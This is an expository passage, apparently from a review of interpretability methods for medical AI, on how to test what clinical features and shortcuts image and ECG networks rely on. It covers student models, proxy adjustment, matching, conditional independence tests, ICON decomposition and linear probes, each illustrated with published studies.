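The non-linear students left about 30% of the variance unexplained. Attia and colleagues conclude that the networks also find novel features, which seem to contribute to their superior performance. They say the unexplained variance could also come from imprecise definitions of the standard measurements, or from false associations the networks learned from their training data. Their results do not rule out either explanation.

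Imprecise measurement could account for a lot of the unexplained variance. If a network responded only to the true width of one wave, and the software measured that width with a reliability of 0.7, even a perfect student model would reach an R² of only 0.7. Many of the 245 measurements overlap, so their errors would partly average out, and the actual loss in R² is probably smaller.

*The cost of explainability in artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiogram models* suggests that ECG networks could learn false associations from pacemaker spikes and from faint high-frequency signals that often come from muscle activity. Either might be medically informative or merely coincide with the outcome in the training data. For instance, if older patients tremble more during the recording, a network could estimate age partly from this muscle activity.

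The list of measurements may also lack features that cardiologists know well. Averaging the beats hides most of the beat-to-beat variation, which doctors use to recognise irregular rhythms. *The cost of explainability* reports that this variation can matter for predicting the risk of death. Some of the 30% could therefore be ordinary information about rhythm.

Researchers can test each of these explanations:

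| Possible source of the unexplained part | Check |
|---|---|
| The student is too simple | Fit a more flexible student on more cases and see whether R² rises |
| The measurements are imprecise | Measure each feature twice and see whether the averages explain more |
| The list lacks known features | Add them, such as beat-to-beat variation |
| The network uses shortcuts | Add the hospital, the machine and the presence of a pacemaker to the student's features |
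| Training left random quirks | Retrain the network and see whether the unexplained parts of the two sets of scores correlate |
| The network found something new | Subtract the student's prediction from the score and see whether the difference predicts the outcome at other hospitals |

Attia and colleagues report how closely the students match the networks, but not how well the students predict patients' actual age or sex. If a student were as accurate as the network, the remaining 30% would not improve predictions. So their claim that novel features improve performance is plausible but untested.

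Sau and colleagues came closer to such a test when they grouped patients by a network's internal features. In three cohorts, the groups still predicted deaths or serious heart problems after the team adjusted for standard ECG measurements. Among the British civil servants, one group's death rate was 61% higher than the reference group's (95% confidence interval 16% to 124%) after adjustment for age, heart rate and four other ECG measurements. This suggests that the network's features carry information that those measurements miss, but five measurements are far fewer than 245. In the Brazilian cohort used to define the groups, doctors had judged the ECGs of 92,138 patients normal. Among these patients, the difference between the groups was no longer significant after adjustment for age, sex and illnesses.

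Some newer studies build the student from features that nobody chose in advance. *Artificial intelligence−enhanced electrocardiography for hypertension* and *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography to predict regurgitant valvular heart diseases* both use a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an average heartbeat into a short list of numbers and redraws the beat from them. A linear regression predicts the original model's output from these numbers. Both studies then vary each of the three most significant numbers to see how the redrawn beat changes.

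This can reveal a change in shape that has no name in cardiology, but readers also need the R² to know how much of the score such changes explain.

### A bowel cancer network and 200 kinds of tissue

In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning* (2021), Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues used regressions of this kind to find a feature that pathologists could learn to recognise. They trained a network on slides from 3,652 patients to predict death from bowel cancer. In two further sets of 1,239 and 738 patients, it predicted death from the disease within five years with AUCs of 0.70 and 0.69.

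The team first tried to explain the scores with standard clinical features, including age, sex, tumour grade, depth of invasion and spread to the lymph nodes. Together these explained 18% of the variance in both sets.

The other 82% of the score contained some predictive information. Adding the score to the clinical features raised the AUC from about 0.68 to 0.73 in the first set and from 0.68 to 0.72 in the second. But all the patients came from Graz, so a shortcut specific to that hospital's slides could have contributed to the gain in both sets.

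To describe what else the network might be responding to, the team divided the slides into squares about half a millimetre wide. A separate network, trained to judge the similarity of everyday photographs, turned each square into a list of numbers. An algorithm sorted 100,000 squares into 200 clusters of similar appearance. The team then calculated the percentage of each patient's tumour squares in each cluster and used these percentages to predict the risk score.

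| Features used to predict the score | Adjusted R², first set | Adjusted R², second set |
|---|---|---|
| Standard clinical features | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Ten selected clusters | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| All 200 clusters | 0.73 | 0.80 |

Wulczyn and colleagues fitted these regressions separately within each set and did not test them on held-out patients. They corrected for the number of features with the adjusted R²,

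adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²)(*n* − 1)/(*n* − *p* − 1),

where *n* is the number of patients and *p* the number of features. This estimates how much the best possible weights would explain. Weights estimated from a few hundred patients are less accurate, so they would explain less in new patients. A standard approximation, which assumes bell-shaped features, gives about 68% and 73% for the two 200-cluster regressions. That is still far more than the clinical features explain.

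Unlike lymph node spread, the clusters are not established clinical features. Pathologists described only the ten selected clusters, so 57% to 61% is a better estimate of how much of the score people can interpret. Even this estimate includes one cluster of out-of-focus regions, mostly showing low-grade tumour. In the first set, patients with more of these squares had lower risk scores. The low-grade tumour may explain this, but the network could also have been responding to the blur, an image fault. A student can therefore explain part of a score through a shortcut.

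### The tumour-adipose feature

The cluster most strongly associated with high scores shows small groups of moderately to poorly differentiated tumour cells (cells that have lost much of their normal structure) beside a lot of fat. Wulczyn and colleagues called it the tumour-adipose feature. When they ran the network on individual squares, those in this cluster averaged 2.76. The next-highest cluster averaged 0.97, and squares showing tumour inside lymph or blood vessels, an established danger sign, averaged 1.03.

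The percentage of a tumour's squares in this one cluster predicted five-year survival almost as well as the full network did, with an AUC of 0.66 compared with the network's 0.68. It also predicted survival among patients whose tumours were all at the same depth stage, T3. This suggests that the feature isn't just a sign of a deep tumour, which was a possibility because fat lies in the outer layers of the bowel wall.

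The team then tested whether people could learn to recognise the cluster. Two pathologists and three other researchers, all of whom co-wrote the paper, studied 50 example squares and practised on 50 more with feedback. They then judged 200 new squares, half of which belonged to the cluster, so guessing would have given 50% agreement. The pathologists agreed with the clustering algorithm on 87.0% and 90.5% of squares, and the other three on 90.0% to 95.5%.

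Recognising the feature in a small square is easier than grading a whole tumour. *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues, 2023) reports a test on whole tumours from 258 patients at a hospital in Monza, Italy. Two pathologists examined the glass slides under a microscope without knowing the patients' outcomes, and graded the feature as absent, present in one place, present in several places or widespread.

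The pathologists gave the same grade in 72% of cases. In 90% of cases, they agreed on whether the tumour-adipose feature was widespread (kappa 0.69). After adjustment for cancer stage, patients with the widespread feature had a death rate 1.87 times that of patients without it (confidence interval 1.23 to 2.85).

In the main planned analysis, patients who had the feature in several places or more died at 1.55 times the rate of all other patients (interval 1.07 to 2.25). For deaths from the cancer itself, the ratio was 1.86, but with only 36 such deaths the interval ran from 0.95 to 3.62. Only patients with the widespread form had a higher overall death rate than patients without the feature, while those with it in one place or several had about the same rate. L'Imperio and colleagues nevertheless describe the association as depending on quantity.

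This is good evidence that the student-type analysis led to a useful prognostic sign, although it comes from one hospital and two pathologists. It does not show that the network uses the feature, because the pathologists' grades would predict survival equally well if the network had never existed.

Pathologists in Augsburg, Germany, had independently described a similar sign, the direct contact between tumour and fat mentioned in the previous section. Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024), in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*, looked for this contact in 175 published squares from the tumour-adipose cluster. They found it in all 25 of the most typical squares and in 67% overall. In many of the others, a strip of connective tissue or inflammation separated the tumour from the fat. In a few, the tissue beside the fat was inflammation or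 nerve tissue that resembled tumour. None of the 125 squares outside the cluster showed direct contact.

The cluster is therefore broader than the sign pathologists had defined, and the extra cases may be less closely tied to survival. Among 138 tumours without direct contact, the tumour-adipose feature was not associated with significantly worse survival. The sample was small, so the analysis could have missed a moderate difference.

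The evidence for direct contact between tumour and fat is stronger. *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)* (Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues, 2026) combined seven groups of patients, totalling 5,932. Patients whose tumours touched fat died of the cancer at 1.77 times the rate of other patients (1.55 to 2.01). All the studies were retrospective, and there were too few to test for publication bias.

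Other networks have identified similar tissue. *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors* found that the image feature most strongly associated with spread to the lymph nodes was a mixture of fat, inflammatory cells and occasional tumour cells. Reitsam and colleagues' 2024 review found direct contact between tumour and fat in only 11 of 35 published image squares showing this mixture, so the mixture is related to the tumour-adipose feature but not the same.

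The regression on 349 bowel tumours from the previous section is another example. Reitsam and colleagues predicted their network's risk score from just three features and obtained an R² of 0.296. Direct contact with fat was associated with a score 1.15 points higher, and spread to the lymph nodes with a score 0.22 points higher. Depth of invasion made no significant difference once the other two features were in the regression.

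Three features explained more of this score than the whole clinical list explained in Graz, although the networks and patients differed. The same features distinguished high-risk from low-risk scores with an AUC of only 0.689. Reitsam and colleagues conclude that the features do not fully explain the score.

### Why a close match does not show how the network works

R² can vary widely with the student model and the features it receives. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) compares several ways to explain a language network's essay scores. Features chosen from theories of writing explained 33% to 57% of the variation in scores, depending on the essay topic and the quality being graded. Random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, explained 81% to 95% in held-out essays. The paper still treats the forests' feature rankings as descriptions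 of the forests, not as direct measurements of the network's internals.

The stroke network from the first section, which relies mainly on the yellowing of the lens, shows why this caution is needed. An investigator who has not thought of yellowing might give the student each patient's age and artery width instead. If age has a correlation of 0.9 with the score, because older lenses are yellower, the student will explain at least 81% of the variance using information that the network never receives or does not use. Cataract surgery, which replaces the yellow lens with a clear one, would reveal the difference by lowering the network's score but not the student's prediction.

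R² also averages over all patients, so it can hide a large error in a few. The same network raises the score when it detects a small bleed, which appears in 1 photograph in 2,000. If a bleed adds 0.5 to the score, and scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, bleeds account for only about 1.25% of the variance. A student that ignored bleeds could reach an R² of nearly 0.99 and still be wrong by 0.5 for every patient who had one. Researchers should therefore also look at the images where the student's prediction is furthest from the network's score, because rare features will be concentrated among them.

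## Ruling out a proxy

The imaginary stroke network from the first section gives higher scores to patients with narrow arteries, but only because it responds to yellowing of the lens, which, like narrowing, comes with age. Yellowing is a proxy for narrowing. Researchers who have only scores and annotations cannot redraw the arteries to test this, but they can check whether the correlation between scores and narrowing remains when they hold yellowing constant.

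### How large a correlation a proxy can produce

Call the score *S*, the parameter *P* (narrowing of the arteries) and the proxy *Q* (yellowing), and rescale each to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the score depends on yellowing in a straight line, and on nothing else related to the arteries, then

*S* = *aQ* + *e*,

where *a* is the correlation between *S* and *Q*, and *e* is unrelated to *Q* and *P*. The correlation between two rescaled quantities is the average of their product. Multiplying both sides by *P* and averaging therefore gives

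r(*S*, *P*) = r(*S*, *Q*) × r(*Q*, *P*).

If the score correlates with yellowing at 0.8, and yellowing correlates with narrowing at 0.7, the score will correlate with narrowing at 0.56, even though the network does not use the arteries.

The partial correlation is what remains between *S* and *P* after holding *Q* constant:

r(*S*, *P* | *Q*) = [r(*S*, *P*) − r(*S*, *Q*) × r(*Q*, *P*)] / √{[1 − r(*S*, *Q*)²] × [1 − r(*Q*, *P*)²]}.

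Here the numerator is 0.56 − 0.8 × 0.7, so the partial correlation is zero, as it should be.

This works only if the measurements of yellowing are perfect. Suppose a grader rates it with a reliability of 0.8. The grades then have a correlation of √0.8, or about 0.89, with the true yellowing. Their correlation with the score falls from 0.8 to 0.72, and their correlation with narrowing falls from 0.7 to 0.63. Adjusting for the grades leaves

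(0.56 − 0.448) / √(0.488 × 0.608) ≈ 0.21.

The network still doesn't use the arteries, but the adjusted analysis suggests that it does. The p-value of this false partial correlation would be about 0.04 with 100 patients and below one in a billion with 1,000.

| Reliability of the yellowing grades | False partial correlation between score and narrowing |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.12 |
| 0.8 | 0.21 |
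| 0.6 | 0.34 |
| 0.4 | 0.43 |

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, found that this problem can push the false positive rate close to 100% in large samples. The rate was highest at moderate reliability, which would mean a slightly better measurement could raise it. Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, traced this peak to an assumption that the parameter and the proxy are always equally reliable. If only the proxy's reliability improves, the false correlation falls steadily, as in the table.

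Researchers can apply Spearman's correction for measurement error to both of the proxy's correlations before calculating the partial correlation. In the example, this returns the partial correlation to zero. But they need an accurate estimate of the proxy's reliability. If they assume it is 0.9 when it is really 0.8, a false partial correlation of about 0.13 remains.

### Comparing cases with the same outcome

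The most obvious proxy is often the outcome itself. Spisak (2022), in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models*, points out that a model that makes no use of a variable can still produce scores that correlate with it, if the variable is related to the outcome and the model predicts the outcome well. A simple remedy is to compare scores only among cases with the same outcome.

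Reimers, Penzel and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features*, tested whether networks that diagnose skin lesions from photographs use the features in the ABCD rule. Dermatologists use this rule to look for melanoma, scoring a lesion's asymmetry, border, colour and dermoscopic structures (patterns visible through a skin magnifier). The team examined 23 outputs, 15 from classifiers for a single diagnosis and eight from an ensemble covering eight diagnoses. Among lesions with the same diagnosis, they used three statistical tests to look for a relationship between each output and each feature, and counted a feature as used if at least two tests found one at p < 0.01.

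| Feature | Outputs that followed it, out of 23 |
|---|---|
| Asymmetry | 9 |
| Border | 15 |
| Colour of the lesion | 6 |
| Patient's age | 20 |
| Patient's skin colour | 14 |
| Patient's sex | 4 |
| Coloured patches beside the lesion | 22 |

All nine melanoma classifiers followed asymmetry and border, but nearly every output also followed the coloured patches, which have nothing to do with the lesion. If the team had tested only the features in the ABCD rule, the results would have been reassuring.

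The team included four negative controls, such as the lesion's angle in the photograph. Only 2 of the 92 comparisons were positive, and both involved the ensemble and the image's archive number. Reimers and colleagues treat the archive number as nearly meaningless, but images from the same source have consecutive numbers, so the ensemble may have been responding to something specific to a clinic or camera.

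Holding the outcome constant is not enough to show that the model uses a feature, because a proxy can still link the feature to the score within each outcome group. Among people who never had a stroke, for example, the older ones still have yellower lenses and narrower arteries. Suppose stroke correlates at 0.4 with yellowing, and is related to narrowing and to the score only through yellowing. Adjusting for stroke then lowers the correlation between score and narrowing only from 0.56 to 0.52.

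The coloured patches present the same difficulty. They come mostly from a study of moles in children, and every image with a patch shows a benign lesion. Comparing only benign lesions removes the link between patches and diagnosis, but the patches still correlate with childhood and with that study's equipment, so the networks could be responding to the look of children's skin. Reimers and colleagues argue that a feature can be related to a classifier's output within diagnosis groups only if the classifier uses that feature. They assume that an image consists of the feature and other features independent of it, but acknowledge that meaningful features don't separate so neatly.

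Adjusting for the outcome can even create a correlation. Suppose two signs each occur independently in half of all patients, and patients are ill if and only if they have at least one. Among the ill, everyone without the first sign has the second, but only half of those with the first sign have both. A network that detects only the first sign will therefore give lower scores, on average, to ill patients who have the second. An investigator who looked only at ill patients would find a correlation between the score and the second sign, even though the network doesn't detect that sign.

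### Matching, and a shortcut in hip X-rays

Matching means comparing cases that are alike in everything except the feature of interest, such as patients with equally yellow lenses but different artery widths. The Guangdong study used a simple version of this by selecting embryos with the same grade.

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, used matching to find out how a network recognised fractures on hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. The network had an AUC of 0.78 on 5,970 test images, 207 of them with a fracture. The team knew each patient's age, sex and body mass index, and whether the patient reported pain or a recent fall. They also had records of how the hospital handled the examination, including the scanner, the department and whether the doctor had marked the order as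 a priority.

They paired each fracture image with the most similar image without a fracture, using more variables each time, and recalculated the AUC.

| How the team chose images without a fracture | Images | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 416 | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 405 | 0.76 |
| Matched on all five patient variables | 416 | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient and hospital variables | 411 | 0.52 (0.46 to 0.58) |

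Once the two groups were alike in both patient and hospital variables, the network did no better than guessing. A check against clinical features alone would have missed this, because the network still scored 0.67, well above chance, after matching on all five patient variables. Researchers would naturally have concluded that it was detecting fractures. Even the fall from 0.76 to 0.67 may partly reflect the hospital variables, since matching on symptoms also happened to even out the odds of fracture between the two most-used scanners.

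Without any image, the hospital variables predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for the network. The X-rays also contained information about some of these variables. A classifier trained to identify the scanner model from the X-ray reached an AUC of 1.00.

The model's design probably encouraged the shortcut. The team shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels, ran it through a network trained on everyday photographs, and fitted the fracture classifier to only ten numbers summarising the result. This process could easily lose a thin crack. The team ran the same check on another group's network, which took an enlarged cut-out of the hip joint as input and was trained on about twice as many images. Its AUC was 0.99 both before and after matching, although there were fewer variables to match on.

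Matching discards most of the data, and the cases that remain may be unusual. The average age was 61 in the full hip test set but 74 in the fully matched one. Even the closest available match may still differ from the case it is paired with. The most important weakness is that researchers can match only on what someone recorded, and the name of the scanner may not be enough. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, on a technique that makes images from the sound produced by pulses of light, warns that a single device can leave a changing trace as its sensors age or its software is updated. If a hospital scans its patients first and the healthy volunteers a year later, a network could use that trace to tell the two groups apart, so the date of each scan is worth recording too.

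### Tests that allow for curved relationships

Partial correlation keeps all the cases, but it removes only the straight-line part of the proxy's influence. The earlier model, for example, gives high risks to both slow and fast heart rates. If a blood marker is also high at both extremes, it will correlate with the risk because both depend on heart rate. A straight-line adjustment for heart rate removes none of this correlation, because neither the risk nor the marker has a straight-line relationship with heart rate. Spisak found in simulations that even rank-based partial correlation gives false positives when the relationships are modestly curved or the scores are not bell-shaped. Both conditions are common with the outputs of machine-learning models.

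Conditional independence tests check more generally whether the parameter still provides information about the score once the proxy is known. One of them, the generalised covariance measure, has three steps:

1. Predict the score from the proxy with a flexible method, such as a random forest, and keep the errors.
2. Predict the parameter from the proxy in the same way, and keep those errors.
3. Test whether the two sets of errors correlate.

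If the flexible method captures how heart rate affects both the risk and the blood marker, the errors in that example will be unrelated.

Spisak's partial confounder test first models how the suspect variable depends on the outcome. It then shuffles the variable's values among the cases many times, favouring orders that preserve this dependence, and counts how often a shuffled version explains the score as well as the original does. The test requires no retraining and makes no assumptions about the distribution of the scores. The standard version holds only the outcome constant, so it can't rule out another proxy by itself, but the same procedure works with a measured proxy in place of the outcome.

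No such test works in every situation. Spisak cites a theorem by Rajen Shah and Jonas Peters showing that, without some assumption about how the variables are distributed, a test that controls false positives cannot usefully detect real relationships. The choice of test can therefore change the result. In the skin study, the linear test found a relationship with dermoscopic structures in 4 of the 23 outputs, while a test sensitive to curved relationships found one in 20. Reimers and colleagues suggest the difference arises because lesions with many structures are harder to classify but not more likely to receive any particular diagnosis.

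The p-values are also easy to misread. *Can we predict sleep health based on brain features?* used Spisak's partial test and a "full" test, whose null hypothesis is that a suspect variable accounts for the entire link between prediction and outcome. A small p-value in the full test shows that the model is not driven entirely by that variable, but the model could still be driven mostly by it.

Researchers can also apply these tests to the images themselves. *Deep Nonparametric Conditional Independence Tests for Images* (Simnacher, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used a network to turn each brain scan into a list of numbers, then tested whether those numbers were related to personality traits after accounting for confounders. The results supported earlier studies that had found no relationship. A test like this can settle some cases before anyone looks at the score, because if an image contains no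 information about a parameter beyond what the proxy provides, a score calculated from the image can't contain any either.

### How adjustment can remove a real effect

Suppose years of high blood pressure narrow the arteries of the eye, and a different stroke network bases its score on the narrowing. The score correlates with blood pressure, but the correlation disappears after adjusting for artery width. Blood pressure still affects the score, because a patient whose pressure had stayed low would have wider arteries and a lower score. Here artery width (*Q*) is a step between blood pressure (*P*) and the score. Zoh and colleagues show that this can produce exactly the same correlations as when *Q* is a common cause of both. Researchers cannot distinguish the two situations from the data alone, so they need to know from other research whether the parameter causes the proxy.

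Adjustment can also credit the wrong feature. Suppose a network uses only *P*, its score has a correlation of 0.8 with *P*, and *Q* has a correlation of 0.95 with *P*. If software measures *Q* perfectly but experts grade *P* with a reliability of 0.7, the partial correlation with the score, adjusting each feature for the other, will be 0.17 for *P* and 0.51 for *Q*. *Q* will look more important, although the network ignores it, because it is measured more accurately.

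Variables that look purely technical can also be related to the disease. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, notes that the scanner, the stain and the hospital may correlate with a disease's severity or its visibility in the image. If one hospital treats most of the advanced cancers, adjusting for hospital removes part of the correlation between a score and tumour grade, even if the network responds to the grade. Leaving hospital out of the adjustment is also risky. The review describes a comparison of 20 general-purpose pathology networks on tissue from 34 medical centres, in which several networks arranged the images more by centre than by biology.

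Sinha and Raamana (2025), in *Indiscriminate adjustment for confounders is worse than you think*, criticise adjusting for every available variable in the belief that it can do no harm. A better approach is to write down why each variable might affect the parameter or the score, and to report the correlation with and without the adjustment.

### Data in which the features come apart

A more direct remedy is to find cases in which the parameter and the proxy are not correlated. For the stroke network, these could be people who have had cataract surgery. If the correlation between score and artery width disappears among them, yellowing was probably responsible. Researchers can also draw a new auditing dataset from a larger one, taking equal numbers of patients with narrow and wide arteries at each level of yellowing.

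Cases that separate the two features may not exist. A study of brain scans, described below, could not separate employment from age because its youngest group contained no retired people. Separating two features also doesn't rule out a third. Older patients have other visible signs of age besides yellow lenses, and a network might respond to those as well.

### ICON decomposition

The remedies so far deal with one or a few suspected proxies. Rane and colleagues developed ICON (Independent Canonical Concepts) to audit a network against dozens of characteristics, or "concepts", at once. It divides the variation in a layer's numbers among the concepts and reports how much it cannot assign to any of them.

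1. Run the network on the auditing dataset and record the numbers that one layer computes for each case. List each case's concepts and its outcome alongside, and rescale everything to the same spread.
2. Find the weighted sum of the layer's numbers and the weighted sum of the concepts that vary together most strongly. Statisticians call this partial least squares.
3. Subtract this pair of sums from the data and look for the next pair. Stop when a new pair accounts for less than 1% of the total association.
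4. For each pair, predict the layer's sum from the concepts, adding them one at a time in order of their weights. Credit each concept with the extra variation it explains.
5. Add up each concept's credits across the pairs and express them as a share of all the variation in the layer.
6. Repeat for other layers, up to the final output.

The order in step 4 suppresses proxies. When two concepts overlap, the one with the larger weight receives all the variation they share. If yellowing and narrowing were the only concepts, ICON would assign 64% of the variation in the stroke network's score to yellowing and none to narrowing, leaving 36% unexplained.

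Measurement error also affects ICON. If the yellowing grades had a reliability of 0.8, yellowing would receive a share of 51% and narrowing 2%, which is still a fair description. But if the reliability fell below 0.49, the grades would correlate less with the score than narrowing does. Narrowing would then come first and receive 31%, although the network does not use it.

Rane and colleagues tested the method on small artificial images in which they controlled what each concept affected. Of 100 concepts, 15 influenced the image. Two of those also influenced the outcome and so acted as shortcuts. The other 85 had no effect on the image, though many correlated with a concept that did. The team trained 90 networks and compared ICON with seven other methods, including linear probes and concept activation vectors, which look for a direction associated with a concept in a layer of the network.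 They measured error on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 meant a perfect division of importance.

| Part of the network | ICON | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Second-to-last hidden layer | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Last hidden layer | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Final output (a single number) | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Partial R², the drop in a regression's R² when one concept is left out, was the best method for the final output. For a single score, ordinary regression did as well as ICON, so researchers who have only a model's scores lose little by using regression. ICON does better inside the network, especially with few cases. Its error levelled off at about 250 cases, while partial R² needed about 5,000 to match it in the last hidden layer.

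An error of 0.34 still means that ICON assigned about a third of the importance to the wrong concepts. The simulation was also favourable to ICON because the 15 concepts that influenced the image were independent of one another. The clinical features that a network really uses are often correlated, as an embryo's timings are. Giving all the variation two such features share to the stronger one would understate the importance of the other.

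### Skin photographs with an artefact

In their next experiment, the team pasted the microscope-lens artefact mentioned in the first section into photographs of melanoma. They trained ten networks, with the artefact in between 0 and 90% of the melanoma images. As the artefact became more frequent, it added more to the networks' accuracy, up to 7 percentage points. ICON's estimate of how much of the variation in the output the artefact could explain also rose, from about 0 to 43%.

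They then audited the network that had never seen the artefact, using test images in which the correlation between the artefact and melanoma was raised from 0.30 to 0.94. The network was the same throughout, so a proper audit should not be affected. ICON assigned the artefact less than 1% in the last two layers every time, but the linear probe's estimate rose to as much as 12%.

In a similar test, they pasted a timestamp into images that already had the microscope artefact, then audited a network that had learned to use the artefact but had never seen a timestamp. ICON again assigned the timestamp less than 1%. One version of concept activation vectors assigned it about 9%, and another varied between 0.5% and 11%.

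Rane and colleagues treat zero as the correct answer in both tests because the networks could not have learned to rely on an artefact that was absent from training. But an unfamiliar artefact can still affect an output by accident, for instance if it resembles the edge of a lesion. Comparing each network's output for the same photograph with and without the artefact could have confirmed that zero was correct.

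### Binge drinking and brain age

The team also used 30 concepts, covering health, income, mental state and scanner settings, to audit two networks trained on brain scans from the UK Biobank, a large health study. The first network distinguished people who reported binge drinking at least weekly from people who reported never doing so. It was right 60.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the ICON analysis, sex explained about 40% of the variation in the network's output, and drinking status explained essentially nothing more. Men were more common among the binge drinkers, and sex is easy to see in a brain scan.

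To check this, they retrained the network on a sample in which sex was unrelated to drinking, and accuracy fell to 53.3%. About two thirds of the network's advantage over guessing had therefore depended on sex. The remaining 3.3 points may not be due to chance alone, because the margin of error with about 1,200 test participants is just under 3 points. The retrained network is a different network, so its accuracy measures how much can be learned without sex as a clue and is only indirect evidence of what the original had learned.

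The second network estimated people's ages with an average error of 2.89 years. ICON attributed about 77% of the variation in the network's estimates to actual age and less than 1% to the other concepts it identified, leaving about 22% unexplained. The linear probe ranked employment status, sex, reaction time, household income and blood pressure highest. Several of these change with age.

Rane and colleagues took the five concepts that each method ranked highest after age, eight in all, and checked them in two other ways. First, they drew test sets in which a concept no longer varied with age. They managed this for six of the eight, and the average error changed by at most 0.07 years. Second, they applied the generalised covariance measure, holding age and the other seven concepts constant.

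| Concept | ICON share | Probe score | p-value, conditional test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of scan | 0.4% | 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Reaction time | 0.1% | 0.082 | < 0.001 |
| How often the person drinks alcohol | 0.1% | 0.007 | < 0.001 |
| Position of the scanner table | 0.1% | 0.000 | 0.48 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0.1% | 0.072 | 0.0065 |
| Household income | 0.0% | 0.072 | 0.011 |
| Sex | 0.0% | 0.108 | 0.44 |
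| Employment status | 0.0% | 0.360 | 0.15 |

The three significant concepts are the three that ICON ranked highest, which Rane and colleagues take as a sign that even ICON's very small shares reflect real dependence. This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because blood pressure narrowly missed the corrected threshold of 0.0063 and ICON's second to fifth concepts all have the same share after rounding. The evidence against the probe's ranking is much stronger, since neither check supports its top two concepts, employment status and sex. The link with scan date is tiny but fits the concern about scanners changing over time.

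Rane and colleagues state three limits of ICON. It assumes that a layer represents concepts linearly, so it can underestimate a concept that the layer represents differently. The unexplained share includes both such cases and concepts missing from the list, and ICON cannot separate the two. It also cannot discover a concept that nobody supplied. Because ICON only measures associations, Rane and colleagues recommend following it with targeted checks like the two above.

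ICON can also understate how much a network relies on known biology. It includes the outcome among the concepts, partly to stand in for biological features that are not on the list. Suppose the brain-age network estimates age mainly from the size of the brain's fluid-filled spaces, and that measurement is added to the list. If actual age correlates more strongly with the network's estimate than their size does, ICON will assign the shared variation to age and give the fluid-filled spaces a share near zero. A low share is therefore weak evidence that a network ignores a biological feature closely tied to the outcome, though it is still good evidence against a shortcut such as scanner position.

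## Reading a parameter from the model's hidden layers

A network can compute a clinical parameter in its hidden layers and still give a score that doesn't vary with it. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on hospital discharge summaries, asking which of 17 disease categories the main diagnosis belonged to. In an extreme case, the medical model II-Medical-8B gave the same answer for about 98% of the summaries and was right 6.2% of the time, compared with 5.9% for guessing. Yet the values in its hidden layers separated the true category from the others more clearly than those of any other model in the study.

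The prompt paired some category names with the wrong diagnosis codes, such as circulatory disease with the codes for respiratory disease. That may have lowered the models' accuracy, but it doesn't explain why one model gave the same answer almost every time. Someone who compared only that model's answers with the diagnoses would have concluded that the model contained no information about the diagnoses.

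### Fitting a linear probe

The simplest way to look for a parameter inside a network is a linear probe:

1. Run the network on the auditing dataset and record the numbers that one layer computes for each case.
2. Divide the cases into two parts, keeping all of a patient's cases together.
3. On the first part, find the weights that best predict the parameter from the layer's numbers.
4. On the second part, compare the predictions with the annotations, using R² for a measurement and AUC for a yes-or-no feature.
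5. Repeat for other layers.

If *h* is the list of numbers for one case and *p* is its annotated parameter, the probe predicts *w*·*h* + *b*. Here *w* holds one weight for each number, *w*·*h* is the weighted sum, and *b* is a constant. Ridge regression, a common choice for measurements, picks the weights that minimise

Σ(*p* − *w*·*h* − *b*)² + λ|*w*|².

The second term penalises large values in the probe's weights. Without it, the probe can fit chance patterns when a layer has many numbers and the dataset is small. Training the probe does not change the network's own weights.

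In an image network, each layer usually has many channels, each producing a grid of numbers that shows where in the image it responded. Researchers often average each grid to one number. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026), a study of brain scans, did this at five stages of a network, giving 48 numbers per person at the first stage and 768 at the last. Averaging makes probes practical, but it can dilute a feature that occupies a small part of the image, and a probe might miss the small bleed in the stroke example for this reason alone.

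A small neural network can replace the weighted sum. If it predicts the parameter much better, the layer contains the parameter in a form that a linear probe can't read.

### Heart rate in a network trained on age

For each standard ECG feature that their software measured, Attia and colleagues fitted linear probes to the 640 numbers inside their age and sex networks. They used the same two sets of 50,000 recordings as for the student models, one for fitting and one for testing.

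| Measurement | R² from the age network | R² from the sex network |
|---|---|---|
| Average time between beats | 0.835 | 0.818 |
| Greatest height of the R wave, the tall spike of each beat | 0.824 | 0.862 |
| Width of the QRS complex | 0.670 | 0.753 |
| QT interval | 0.620 | 0.604 |
| PR interval, from the start of a beat to its main spike | 0.429 | 0.368 |
| Duration of the T wave, which follows the spike | 0.248 | 0.255 |

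The R-wave and T-wave figures come from whichever of the 12 leads gave the best result.

A probe can succeed just because the parameter is correlated with the outcome. If the 640 numbers contained only an estimate of age, a probe could still recover anything that changes with age. Attia and colleagues checked for this by calculating how much of the variation in each measurement age explained. Age explained 13% of the variation in R-wave height, while the probe explained 82%. The time between beats, and so heart rate, was almost unrelated to age (0.09%). The age network therefore encodes heart rate separately from age.

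A network trained to estimate age might encode heart rate in its hidden layers for at least two reasons. The first is that heart rate is a by-product of how the early layers process the recording. They slide small filters along it, so each beat produces a response, and a faster heart produces more responses. The last layers may not use these responses to estimate age.

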